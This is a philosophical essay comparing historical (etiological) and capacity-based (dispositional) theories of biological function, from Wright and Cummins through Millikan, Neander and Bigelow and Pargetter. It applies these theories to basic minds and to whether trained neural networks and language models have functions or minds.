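# Etiological and dispositional accounts of function for artificial agents

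## What is in dispute: functions, histories and basic minds

A thing's function is what it is for, or what it contributes to a larger system, as opposed to the other effects it happens to have. Biologists ascribe functions to hearts and feathers, and engineers ascribe them to valves and lines of code. Since the early 1970s philosophers have disagreed about what gives a thing its function. Some say it is the thing's past, usually a history of selection, and others say it is what the thing can do now. The disagreement started in the philosophy of biology and spread to the philosophy of mind, because several theories of mind use functions to explain how a creature's inner states can be about things outside it. It now also bears on artificial agents. A trained neural network has a past quite unlike an organism's, and if functions come from the past, that difference may help determine whether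 such a system can have even a very simple mind.

### The heart and its sound

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. The same contractions produce both effects equally regularly, but physiologists call pumping the function of the heart and treat the sound as a by-product. A theory of function has to explain this difference, and neither regularity nor usefulness is enough to explain it. Noses benefit people who wear glasses by holding the glasses up, but nobody concludes that this is what noses are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the nose as its example of "accidental utility".

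Ascribing a function also seems to explain why the item is there. To say that kidneys are for filtering blood is, roughly, to say why animals have kidneys. The philosopher of biology Garson points out in *Function and Teleology* that this is odd, because a kidney must already be in the body before it can filter anything, so the filtering comes too late to cause the kidney. The puzzle is easy to solve for artefacts. Wipers are on the windscreen because a manufacturer expected them to clear off water and put them there, but we can't explain kidneys this way because they have no manufacturer.

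An item malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. In glomerulonephritis, for example, the kidney's tiny filters swell, and the kidney may stop filtering blood. A pebble does not filter blood either, but it is not malfunctioning, because filtering was never its job. Malfunction therefore implies a standard that the item can fall short of, and philosophers often call functions "normative" for this reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the word usually means only that an item can have a function and be unable to perform it.

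Most theorists want an account of function to deliver all of this, but the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose theory is the main rival to historical ones, rejects the demand about malfunction. Suppose a heart has a hole in the wall between its chambers and leaks too much to circulate blood at the rate life requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on his approach, this heart lacks that function rather than failing at it. This way of talking may be harmless for a cardiologist, but it is a bigger problem for a theory of mind, because a large part of what such a theory needs to explain is how minds can get things wrong.

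### Two families of answer

On an etiological account, an item's function depends on the causal history that explains why the item is there. Hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts leave descendants. A history-free account appeals only to present facts and dispositions, so hearts are for pumping because of what pumping now does for the body, or for the animal's chances of survival.

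Larry Wright gave the etiological view its first developed philosophical defence in 1973, and Cummins answered with a theory of capacities in *Functional Analysis* (1975). Writers often contrast "etiological" accounts with "dispositional" ones. A disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way in the right circumstances. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if it never breaks. Cummins reasons that if the function of something in a system is to pump, it must be capable of pumping there, so ascribing a function is partly ascribing a disposition. He prefers the word "capacity", which sounds more natural for hearts. For him, an item's function is the capacity that helps to explain something the containing system can do.

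In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) also call functions "truly dispositional", but they mean a narrower class of dispositions. On their theory, an item has a biological function when it gives its bearer a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. They give the example of a bee's sting, which most bees never use but which still has its function because it would help in the right circumstances.

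The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "dispositional" for theories like Bigelow and Pargetter's and discusses Cummins elsewhere, while Garson groups all of them as "consequentialist". When the question is whether history matters, it helps to use "dispositional" broadly for both kinds of theory, since capacities and survival propensities are both things an item has now. The difference between them still matters, because a functional analysis in Cummins's style can show how a body part contributes to a disease, whereas a survival propensity has to help its bearer. A computer program plainly has capacities that other capacities explain, but it is far less clear whether it has anything comparable to survival.

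The two families of theories agree about the healthy heart, and Bigelow and Pargetter expect their theory to give the same result as the etiological one for most biological examples. The theories differ when an item's present abilities do not match its history, as with a diseased kidney. An etiological theorist can say that the kidney belongs to a type that evolution selected for filtering, although this one cannot filter. If a function is just a disposition that the individual item actually has, a kidney that cannot filter does not have the function of filtering. Bigelow and Pargetter can partly avoid this problem because they consider what an organ would do for survival in its natural setting, including a body whose other organs are healthy. This explains how a sound organ keeps its function inside a failing body, but it does not obviously explain how a ruined organ keeps its function.

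### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. Usually it catches a fly, but sometimes it catches a speck that isn't food, and then something has gone wrong.

The frog shows directedness, meaning that it is geared to respond to some things and not others, and its responses can succeed or fail. Whether it also has states with content is a separate question. A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. A person who believes that there is a fly on the window has a state with content, and the belief is false if the thing on the window is a raisin. Some state of the frog's brain might similarly mean "fly here", in which case the speck makes it false. But the frog could equally be described as missing its target without having taken the target to be anything in particular.

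The second description belongs to radical enactivism, a theory of mind that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed. Enactivists in general explain thinking through a creature's active dealings with its surroundings. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin add that the simplest of these dealings involve no content. They call the frog's sort of directedness ur-intentionality, "intentionality" being the philosopher's word for the way mental states are about things or aimed at them. A basic mind is directed at things in its surroundings without representing them as being a certain way. Thompson (2018), in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, quotes the claim that "plenty of human cognition is basic" and explains that, on this theory, content enters only with public language and other shared symbols.

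A state can apparently fail without being false. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain 2021) gives the example of car headlights that come on automatically when the light drops. The sensor can trigger too late and leave the road dark. An engineer could trace this failure to the signal, but describing it does not seem to require saying that the car had a false belief about the dusk. Few people would credit headlights with a mind, so a theory of basic minds presumably needs more than states that track something and sometimes fail, or else it needs functions of a special kind.

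Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between directedness and content. Mann and Pain think that functions can explain more than Hutto and Myin allow, and that some biological signals are true or false because of what they are supposed to correspond to. Thompson objects on different grounds. In the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience as the subject lives it, directedness always comes with content, because a thing always appears to a creature in some way, for instance as relevant to what the creature can do. He would not call the frog's state contentless merely because it cannot be true or false. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "content". One advantage of tying content to truth and accuracy is that it separates the question of whether a system is aimed at anything from the question of whether it represents what it is aimed at.

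### Why rest a mind on functions?

The frog's mistake explains the appeal. Suppose that a state of the frog were directed at whatever sets it off. Both flies and specks set it off, so it would be directed at both, and the frog would not have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for the crude causal theory of content, on which a mental representation stands for whatever causes it. Any apparent error would then count as correct, because whatever caused the representation would be among the things it stands for.

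Functions offer a way to explain misrepresentation. If the frog's snapping mechanism is for catching food, then snapping at a speck is an error because the mechanism fails to perform its function, as a kidney does when it doesn't filter. Garson mentions a further attraction, which is that functions are much more widespread than representations. Hearts, for example, have functions but represent nothing. A theorist who explains minds by functions therefore has some hope of not assuming a mind at the start.

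Teleosemantic theories extend this idea to content, explaining what mental states represent by what they are for. Hutto and Myin keep the functions without the content, and they still rely on history, explaining the frog's sensitivity to its prey by natural selection. The frog's case alone does not require a historical explanation, because catching flies both helped its ancestors and keeps it alive today. Separating explanations based on past selection from those based on present benefit requires a system with no such history, or at least a very different one.

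### What training does to a network

A neural network is a program that uses many simple units to turn one set of numbers into another. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. A large language model, the kind of network behind current chatbots, has billions of weights. The weights and the fixed layout of the units determine how the model responds to any text, apart from any randomness the program adds when it picks words.

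No engineer chooses these numbers one by one. The network starts with more or less random weights, and a procedure called gradient descent improves them. Engineers first define a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad. The procedure then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

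new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

A toy network with a single weight multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If the weight is 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Repeating the step brings the weight ever closer to 3. Real training applies the same rule to billions of weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

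For a language model, most of this happens in pre-training. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. The loss is low if it gave a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that follows. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights using examples of good answers, or feedback from people or automatic checks on the model's own answers. A network's training history is the sequence of data, feedback and weight changes that produced it.

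Training resembles selection because it favours changes for their effects. The most obvious difference is that a network in training need not belong to a population that breeds. Some etiological theorists, however, allow learning to confer functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's proposal that learning from feedback can determine what counts as success, as evolution does for the frog. An etiological account can therefore allow networks to have functions, but those functions depend on how the weights came about.

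The finished weights, however, are just a file of numbers, and the computer that runs the file does not use the training history. A second file with the same numbers would produce the same behaviour on the same machine, even if somebody had typed them at random.

### The argument from present likeness

Some philosophers and scientists cite a language model's training as a reason to think it has no mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sorts such arguments into types. In one type, if training accounts for a model's reports of experience, there is no need to suppose that experience lies behind them. Such arguments use history as evidence. In another type, history disqualifies language models because they "lack the required causal history". That reasoning works only if history has constitutive relevance, meaning that it is part of what makes something have a mind, rather than a cause of its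 having one or evidence that it does.

A history-free account of function seems to threaten that stronger claim:

1. Whether a system has a basic mind depends on its functions and those of its parts.
2. Functions do not depend on history.
3. So two systems that are alike now are alike in whether they have a basic mind, however each was made.

Bigelow and Pargetter imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On an etiological account, nothing in that world has a biological function yet, but they find it hard to believe that its hearts have none. Anyone who agrees with them, and who also bases minds on functions, should say that the frogs in that world have basic minds if ours do. The same reasoning applies to a trained network and a duplicate that arose by chance. Training would explain how the network came to be as it is, but it would not be part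 of what gives the network a mind.

The argument needs tightening in two places. First, the opening premise has to mean that history can matter to having a basic mind only through functions. If a basic mind also required another historical ingredient, the conclusion would not follow. Second, "alike now" has to cover surroundings as well as internal makeup, because for Cummins a capacity counts as a function only within a containing system, and a survival propensity is relative to a habitat. Two identical files of weights are not alike in this sense if one is running a robot and the other is sitting on a disk.

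The more serious difficulty is whether both premises can use the same notion of function. Functions seemed a good basis for the frog's directedness because they supplied a standard by which snapping at a speck could count as a failure. Etiological theorists base that standard on history. Anyone who rejects the appeal to history has to base it on present facts or show that a basic mind can do without it.

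## 1973 to 1975: Wright explains functions by history, Cummins by capacities

When Wright published *Functions* in 1973, most philosophers assumed that ascribing a function to an item should explain why the item is there, but they had trouble showing how it could. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the 1960s, held that to explain a fact is to infer it from laws and other facts. On this view, a heart's function should let us infer that vertebrates have hearts. But an artificial pump can circulate blood too, so from the fact that an animal's blood circulates, we can infer only that the animal contains something that circulates it.

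In response to this failure, Wright kept the assumption that functions explain why things are there but relaxed the standard of explanation, while Cummins dropped the assumption. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993), an explanation under Wright's relaxed standard only has to rule out some of the alternatives.

### Wright's two clauses

For Wright, to say that the function of X is Z means two things:

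1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping satisfies both clauses. It is a consequence of an animal's having a heart, and animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors. The heart's sound is also a consequence of having a heart, but that sound is not why animals have hearts, so the "because" clause excludes it. The clause also excludes lucky benefits, such as noses holding up glasses.

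Wright meant the formula to cover artefacts too. The gnomon, the upright piece of a sundial, casts a shadow that shows the time. Somebody put it there because it would do this, and showing the time is a consequence of its being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wright intended "does" to be tenseless, so that it covers what X did, does or will do. The formula can therefore apply to a new sundial that has yet to cast the relevant shadow, as well as to a heart, where the relevant pumping is in the past.

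Wright's example of oxygen shows why the "consequence" clause is needed. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin, but binding to haemoglobin is not its function. The binding is how oxygen gets into the blood, so it is not a consequence of oxygen's being there. Releasing energy in the body's cells is such a consequence.

The best-known counterexample to Wright's definition is in Christopher Boorse's *Wright on Functions* (1976). A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. After switching the laser on, the scientist notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks them out before they can mend it. Releasing gas is a consequence of the break, and the break is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. By Wright's definition, then, the break has the function of releasing gas, which is absurd.

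The hose satisfies the "because" clause, since an effect can explain why something is still there merely by stopping anyone from removing it. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases to show that the effect need not involve a person. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and the current would wash the small rock away if it didn't. Wright later accepted a similar counterexample, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the electric current keeps him from letting go. He now requires the consequence to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive consequence. This rules out the pole case, but "virtue" still has to be defined for a system that does not live or reproduce. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead repaired the theory by requiring a history of selection.

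The "consequence" clause causes a different problem. If a heart cannot pump, pumping is not a consequence of its being there, so it is hard to see how pumping could still be its function. Wright can answer that X stands for hearts in general, and that pumping is a consequence of there being hearts. But then the broken heart has its function because it belongs to a type, so the theory needs a way to sort items into types as well as a history.

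### Why Cummins rejects explanations of presence

In a footnote, Cummins complains about Wright's use of "because". He writes that if there is a sense in which the heart is there because it pumps and not because it thumps, that sense needs analysis as much as the word "function" does. The hose example supports his complaint, since it relies on an ordinary sense of "because" that has nothing to do with functions.

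Cummins's larger claim is that what a natural item does plays no part in causing it to be there. We can work out the height of a building from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. He thinks it is the same sort of mistake to explain hearts by inferring them from circulation. The inference may be a good way to find out that an animal has a heart, but it does not explain why the animal has one.

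Cummins treats artefacts as only an apparent exception. Saying that a gnomon's shadow tells the time explains why a sundial has one, but he thinks this works only because it gives the reason of whoever put the gnomon there. Strictly, he thinks, that person's belief about the shadow made the difference, rather than the shadow itself. He imagines a ruined building where a block of stone has fallen onto a zodiac mosaic and stuck there. Local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time may well be its function by now, but that does not explain why the block is there.

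Cummins argues that natural selection can't take the place of the missing agent. His counterexample is the contractile vacuole, a small chamber with which some single-celled organisms expel water. In fresh water these organisms constantly absorb water, and the vacuole keeps them from bursting. Some marine species also have the vacuole, although they tend to lose water. Cummins thinks both groups have it for the same reason, so the reason can't be that it prevents bursting. An organism grows the structures its genes specify, whether or not they are useful, and selection can eliminate bad sets of genetic instructions but can't rewrite them.

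This is the weakest part of his case. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, argues that Cummins misrepresents how evolutionary explanations use functions. Selection can explain why a population consists of organisms with vacuoles rather than organisms without them, even though each protozoan inherited its own vacuole. Selection also affects which organisms the next mutation can alter. If the marine species descend from freshwater ones, what the vacuole did for their ancestors may partly explain why they have it. Cummins has not shown that functions never explain why a trait is present, but his theory needs only the weaker claim that functions also explain something else.

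### Taking a headlight system apart

Cummins distinguishes two ways of explaining a system's ability or disposition. One is to bring it under a general law. For example, a cork released under water rises because the water pushes up on it with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, which is more than the cork weighs. The other is to break the capacity down into simpler capacities and describe how their organised exercise adds up to the original one. Cummins calls this organisation a programme, meaning anything a flow chart could set out. His examples include assembly lines and electronic circuit diagrams.

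Automatic headlights make a convenient device to analyse. The capacity to explain is that of lighting the road when daylight fails. A simple version might work like this:

1. A light sensor turns the brightness outside into a voltage.
2. A comparator puts out an "on" signal when the voltage falls below a fixed level.
3. A timer passes the signal on only if it lasts for several seconds, so that the shadow of a bridge has no effect.
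4. A relay, which is a switch that a small current operates, closes the lamp circuit when the signal arrives.
5. The lamps turn the current into light.

The programme is the order in which the parts are wired, so that the output of each sets off the next. No part could light a road at dusk alone. An engineer can analyse a single part in the same way. The relay closes the circuit because it contains a coil that becomes magnetic when current flows and a metal arm that the coil then pulls. Eventually the analysis reaches capacities that physical laws explain directly, such as the cork's capacity to rise.

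The relay also clicks, and the lamps warm the air around them. Neither effect helps to explain how the road gets lit, so neither is a function relative to that explanation. Cummins builds this relativity into his definition. An item *x* has the function of doing F in a system *s*, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if:

- *x* is able to do F in *s*; and
- A gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of how *s* can do G, partly by citing the ability of *x* to do F there.

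In the example, *x* is the relay, F is closing the lamp circuit, *s* is the headlight system, G is lighting the road at dusk, and A is the five-step account.

Cummins's definition does not mention origins or benefits. A relay that fell into the car by accident and happened to complete the circuit would have the same function as one that an engineer installed. Cummins also supposes that flying might cease to help pigeons maintain their species, perhaps because it wasted energy in a place with no predators. He thinks that enabling flight would still be a function of their wings, because we would still need to refer to the wings to explain how pigeons fly.

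### Are causal-role functions too cheap?

Cummins's definition is so undemanding that it may count almost any effect as a function. Doctors listen to hearts to find faulty valves. If we treat the doctor, the stethoscope and the patient as one system, the heart's sound helps to explain that system's capacity to detect a fault. Relative to that explanation, the heart has the function of making a sound. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that, on Cummins's theory, rain clouds have the function of watering crops, because rainfall contributes to the crops' capacity to grow.

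Cummins anticipates the worry with a case of his own. Each part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and together these noises form a general "circulatory noise" whose tempo varies with the heartbeat. All of this is true, but he doesn't think it entitles anyone to say that the heart is for making a throbbing sound. He proposes that an analysis is more worth giving when

- the capacities it cites are much simpler than the capacity it explains;
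- they are different in kind from that capacity; and
- the organisation that connects them is complex.

The circulatory noise does badly on every count, since the larger noise is little more than the sum of smaller ones. The headlights do better, because closing a switch is simpler than responding to dusk and quite unlike it. Cummins admits that these are matters of degree and that there is no sharp point at which talk of functions becomes appropriate. He grants that this "may be philosophically disappointing" but sees no way to avoid it.

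These conditions count against giving the heart's sound a function in circulation, but not in diagnosis. Detecting a faulty valve is much more sophisticated than thumping, and it takes an instrument, a trained ear and some medical knowledge working together. Cummins should probably accept that the sound has a function in diagnosis. He comes close in a footnote, where he remarks that calling the heart a noise-maker would not even sound odd if a psychological explanation appealed to its thumping. This is easier to accept because functions are relative. The sound has a function in diagnosis and none in circulation, and people who speak of "the function of the heart" mean pumping because circulation is the usual topic.

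In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) show that functional anatomists, who study how structures such as bones and muscles work, already use a permissive concept of function close to Cummins's. On one classic definition, a muscle's functions even include capacities that the animal never uses. An anatomist might therefore test a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length, although it never contracts by more than 10 per cent in life. Amundson and Lauder add that anatomists can measure what a muscle can do, but can rarely establish what past selection favoured it for.

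A theory of mind needs a stricter condition, because if having a causal-role function were enough for directedness, rain clouds would be directed at crops. In *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, Conley (2023) describes three responses to such cases: accept the extra functions as real but uninteresting, count only contributions to something special such as survival or a goal, or add a history of design or selection to Cummins's conditions. Someone who wants to explain basic minds without history has to choose the second response and work out which contributions should count.

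### A standard for failure

The more serious objection is that Cummins's account makes malfunction impossible. He holds that an item has a function only if it can perform it, so no item can have a function it is unable to perform.

One reply is to compare the item with others of its kind. According to Godfrey-Smith, if other hearts pump, and their pumping helps to explain circulation, then a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning. Boorse built a theory of disease on a related statistical idea. In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, Wakefield (2014) says that Boorse's theory uses a factual test for disorder, which is whether some internal mechanism fails to perform its biological function. But under a purely statistical standard, a leaking heart would be normal if an epidemic left most hearts leaking. A theorist could avoid this by including hearts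 from before the epidemic, but the standard would then depend on history.

Designers and users can supply a standard too. Cummins grants that people sometimes say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't. He sets this usage aside because brains and organisms have no designers, and because the real function of social institutions and "complex computers" is liable to differ from the intended one.

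Each reply identifies a function that the broken item lacks and that some further standard leads us to expect. Neither gives the item a function in Cummins's sense. Conley complains that this makes a canary's broken wing no different from an ostrich's wing for functional analysis, since neither contributes to flight. He thinks the contradiction depends on an ambiguity, because "able to pump" does not specify the circumstances. A failing heart that could pump well with medication is able to pump well in one sense but not in another.

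He makes this precise by dividing the conditions for a capacity into triggering conditions, which set the behaviour off, and basis conditions, which the item must already meet. Suppose that the headlight relay has corroded contacts. Leaving out everything that it shares with a sound relay, the two compare as follows:

| | Triggering conditions | Basis conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound relay | current | clean contacts |
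| Corroded relay | current, clean contacts | none |

Conley puts two capacities in the same class if they have the same result and the same total set of conditions, however those conditions are divided. By this test both relays have a capacity to close the lamp circuit, but the corroded one needs more triggers. The same analysis of the headlights applies to both cars. If the corroded relay will close the circuit only after a mechanic cleans it, its car will light the road only after that cleaning. Conley then takes one capacity in the class as the standard. An item is dysfunctional if it has the function but even its best capacity needs all the triggers of the standard one and at least one more.

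This removes the contradiction, but Conley leaves open which capacity should be the standard. His candidates for what sets it include statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and human attitudes. He also points out that etiological theorists escape the puzzle by allowing an item to have a function it cannot perform, not by appealing to history as such, and that a theorist who ignores history can allow this too.

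### Parts that nobody designed

Gradient descent sets the weights in a trained network automatically, so no engineer has a reason for a particular weight the way a sundial's maker has a reason for including the gnomon. Wright's formula may still apply. The toy network's single weight ends up near 3 because that value brings the output closer to the right answer, and the better output is a consequence of the weight's being there. Both clauses of the formula seem to hold, although nobody chose the weight and no networks reproduced.

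The hose problem also arises in neural networks. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their inputs sum to less than zero. Training sometimes pushes a unit's weights so far that it outputs zero for every example. Small changes to those weights then make no difference to the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them. The weights persist because they keep the unit's output at zero, much as the break in the hose persisted because it released the gas. By Wright's definition, keeping the output at zero is their function, even if this does nothing for the network. An etiological theory of networks therefore has to separate weights that training settled on for their effects from weights that training can no longer change.

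On Cummins's theory, a unit in a network has a function if its capacity helps to explain something the network can do, such as translating a sentence. Units multiply and add, which is much simpler than translating and quite unlike it, so an analysis that connected the two would be the kind Cummins values most. In 1975 he was already excited by the prospect of building the capacity to solve logic problems out of the capacity to store ones and zeros. Single units may not be the right parts to cite, and interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, have to find out which parts are. Because the theory doesn't consider how the weights came about, any analysis they find will apply equally to an identical network whose weights somebody typed at random.

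It is harder to say what would count as a malfunction in one of these parts. Comparing a unit with its counterparts in other copies of the network does not help, because every copy has the same weights and they all share any flaw. A wrong translation is a failure by the standard of the users' purposes, but we cannot tell from that standard which of the network's billions of weights, if any, was supposed to be different.

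## 1984 to 1994: selection made precise, and a forward-looking rival

Wright's formula could not exclude the leaking hose because it accepted any history in which an effect keeps a thing in place. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan narrowed the kind of history that counts. She called the resulting functions "proper functions", using "proper" in its old sense of "own". She meant the term to apply to words, tools, customs and animal signals as well as to organs, because she thought nearly everything with a purpose has a history of the same general form.

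### From copying to direct functions

Millikan starts with copying. In her sense, one thing copies another if it resembles the original in some respect and would have differed in that respect had the original been different. A photocopy passes this test because a different letter on the original would have produced a different letter on the copy. Two pebbles that happen to have the same shape fail it because neither pebble's shape depends on the other's.

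Millikan calls a group of items that descend from a common model by copying a "reproductively established family". Genes form such families, and so do uses of a word. Hearts don't quite fit this definition, because no heart is copied from another. If a surgeon reshapes a woman's heart, children she has later won't inherit the new shape. Millikan therefore adds a higher-order family, whose members are alike because genes of one family made them and because making them is a function of those genes.

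Roughly, an item then has the direct proper function of doing F if:

1. it belongs to a reproductively established family;
2. some of its ancestors did F because of a feature that the family passes on;
3. things with that feature did F more often than rivals without it; and
4. this difference helps to explain why the family kept reproducing, and so why the item exists.

Hearts meet all four conditions. The break in the hose fails the first, since it is not a copy of anything. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, explains that the comparison with rivals is meant to exclude the stages of repeating cycles. Clouds produce rain, and rain refills the lakes from which new clouds form, so clouds help produce later clouds. But rain-producing clouds did not replace a rival kind of cloud that kept its water.

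An item can have several direct functions in a series. The heart contracts, which moves blood, which brings oxygen to the muscles, and each effect helped ancestors by leading to the next. Millikan sees no reason to call one of them *the* function of the heart.

### How a new thing inherits a purpose

A direct function depends on ancestors, so a newly learned habit or an invention can't have one. Millikan answers that a new item can take its purpose from the mechanism that produced it. Her favourite examples are a chameleon and a honey bee.

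The chameleon's pigment mechanism has the function of matching the skin to whatever is under the animal. This function is relational because it concerns how the skin relates to the surface, not any particular colour. When the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism also has the function of turning the skin brown, which Millikan calls an adapted function. The mechanism loses that function when the animal moves on to a green leaf.

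A bee's dance shows how something a mechanism produces can acquire a function. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and the bees that follow the dance fly in that direction. Suppose the nectar lies in a direction that no bee in this lineage has danced before, so the dance has no ancestors of exactly that form. The mechanism behind it still has the function of sending bees towards nectar by means of dances, so this dance has the derived function of sending them, say, south-south-west.

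Learning works in the same way on this theory. A young sea otter learns from its mother what to eat. If she eats sea urchins, the learning mechanism gives her pup a state whose derived function is to get the pup to collect and eat them. A pup whose mother eats abalone inherits the same mechanism but acquires a state with a different function.

A thing can also fail to perform its derived function. If an inventor builds a can opener on a new principle and it doesn't open cans, Millikan thinks it is still a can opener, because a thing can inherit a purpose from its producer without inheriting the ability to fulfil it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs functions of this sort, partly to explain how a state can represent something that no ancestor's state represented.

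However, the inheritance is only as definite as the producer's own function. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes fruit flies that live at high temperatures for many generations and evolve thicker skins. The skins would also keep out cold, so their function could be either to protect against heat or to insulate. Sober chooses insulation, and Millikan agrees, on the principle that we should describe a function in the most general terms that still explain how the item works. The principle is sensible, but we cannot derive it from the flies' history, because the selection took place entirely in the heat.

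### Neander: selection for pumping

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, gives a shorter definition, which applies only to organisms. An item has the proper function of doing F if:

- items of its type did F in the organism's ancestors;
- doing F added to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is their success in passing on their genes, including the copies that their relatives carry; and
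- this caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the item.

The last condition separates pumping from thumping. Ancestral hearts did both, so any process that preserved the pumping hearts preserved the thumping ones too. Sober illustrates the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" with a toy that contains balls of several sizes and a series of sieves. The smallest balls are all green, so when the toy is shaken, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because a small red ball would also have fallen through and a large green one would have got stuck. Similarly, hearts were selected for pumping, because a silent heart that pumped would have served our ancestors just as well, while a thumping heart that moved no blood would have killed them.

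Because the definition refers to causes of selection, a function can explain why a trait is there. Garson notes that biologists often use functions this way. Someone who says that a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies usually means to explain why zebras have stripes. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, raises an objection much like Cummins's, calling it a fallacy to answer a question about an individual's development with a story about evolution. The objection is fair, since selection doesn't tell us how an embryo builds a heart. But Millikan can reply that nothing has a single cause. If pumping kept an animal's ancestors alive long enough to breed, it is one of the reasons the animal exists, and therefore one of the reasons its heart does.

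Neander's definition also allows for malfunction, because it requires that items of the heart's *type* pumped, not that this heart can. A heart that leaks from birth belongs to the type because of its descent, so it has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. Resemblance could not determine what belongs to the type. As Millikan remarks, a piece of driftwood does not become an oar by looking like one, and it would be hard to say how much a useless can opener has to resemble a working one.

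This solution may look circular, because if we sort organs into types by their functions, we can't then use the types to find the functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Alex Rosenberg reply that biologists can first trace a line of descent through the mechanisms of inheritance, and then divide it where selection for a given effect starts and stops. Neither step requires knowing the function in advance.

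Millikan and Neander disagree about what such a definition is for. William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, so critics objected that he can't have been talking about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is not analysing what anyone means by "function". Her definition is like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which is correct even for people who have never heard of hydrogen. Neander thinks conceptual analysis has a proper place in the philosophy of science, but she analyses the concept that biologists use now, with evolutionary theory in the background. Either answer meets the objection about Harvey. Millikan's also explains why present abilities are such a good guide to functions. In her view, they reliably indicate functions without being what functions consist in, just as litmus paper turning red indicates acid.

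### Bigelow and Pargetter: looking forward

Bigelow and Pargetter think that selected-effects theorists confuse a function with the evidence for it. Sweating helped hot animals survive by cooling them. Suppose that some other trait had also preceded survival many times, but only through a long run of flukes. Bigelow and Pargetter would not say that this trait had a function, because it lacks sweating's standing tendency to help. They conclude that a trait has its function because of this tendency, and that sweating had its function before it had any history of helping animals survive.

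Their definition requires this tendency to enhance survival in the bearer's natural habitat, but they leave the exact meaning of "enhance" open. One simple version would be

P(survival | trait, natural habitat) > P(survival | no trait, natural habitat).

A selectionist can agree about the flukes, since biologists call a run of luck "drift" and distinguish it from selection. Bigelow and Pargetter's more important complaint is that if having a function consists in having contributed to survival, we can't explain a trait's survival by saying that it has a function. They think selected-effects theorists repeat the mistake of Darwin's critics, who said that "the survival of the fittest" is empty because the fittest are simply those that survive. The usual answer to those critics is that fitness is a disposition. A fit animal is likely to survive, just as a fragile glass is likely to break, though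 luck can prevent either.

Bigelow and Pargetter are right that the selected-effects theorist can no longer use this wording, but the loss is small. She can still say that hearts survived because they pumped, as long as she denies that the earliest pumping was already a function. On the propensity account, a heart's present tendency to keep an animal alive may explain why the animal is still alive next year, but it can't explain why the animal has a heart today. To explain that, Bigelow and Pargetter have to cite the tendencies of earlier hearts, which is much the same history their opponents cite.

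Millikan's discussion of present-day usefulness raises another difficulty for the formula. The formula compares having a trait with lacking it, and what happens without the trait depends on what the creature has instead. Millikan asks whether human shoulders have the function of keeping our clothes on. To find out, we would have to know what people without shoulders would be like. When selection has taken place, the comparison has a definite answer because there were actual rivals with alternatives to the trait. Without that history, somebody has to choose which alternative to compare the trait with.

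### A changed habitat and a ruined heart

A grey squirrel in danger runs in a zigzag, which works well against a heavier predator but badly against a car. Suppose somebody builds roads through a wood, and cars soon kill more squirrels than predators do. On the selected-effects account, zigzagging still has the function of evading predators, even though it has become dangerous.

On the propensity account, whether zigzagging has a function depends on which surroundings are the squirrel's natural habitat. Bigelow and Pargetter say that after a sudden change we keep using "natural habitat" for the old environment, and eventually, at no precise point, transfer the term to the new one. So the two accounts agree for the first few years, but later the propensity account implies that zigzagging has lost its function. That seems reasonable, but the old wood is the natural habitat because squirrels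 used to live there, not because of anything in the wood's present condition.

Millikan argues that we can't define a natural habitat without history. She tries several definitions of "normal conditions" for a mouse called Amos. If they were the conditions that mice are in on average, then throwing every other mouse into outer space would make outer space normal for Amos. Defining them as the best conditions for survival also fails, because those would include a world without cats. She concludes that the definition has to mention the conditions in which mice have lived, or in which their dispositions helped them to survive.

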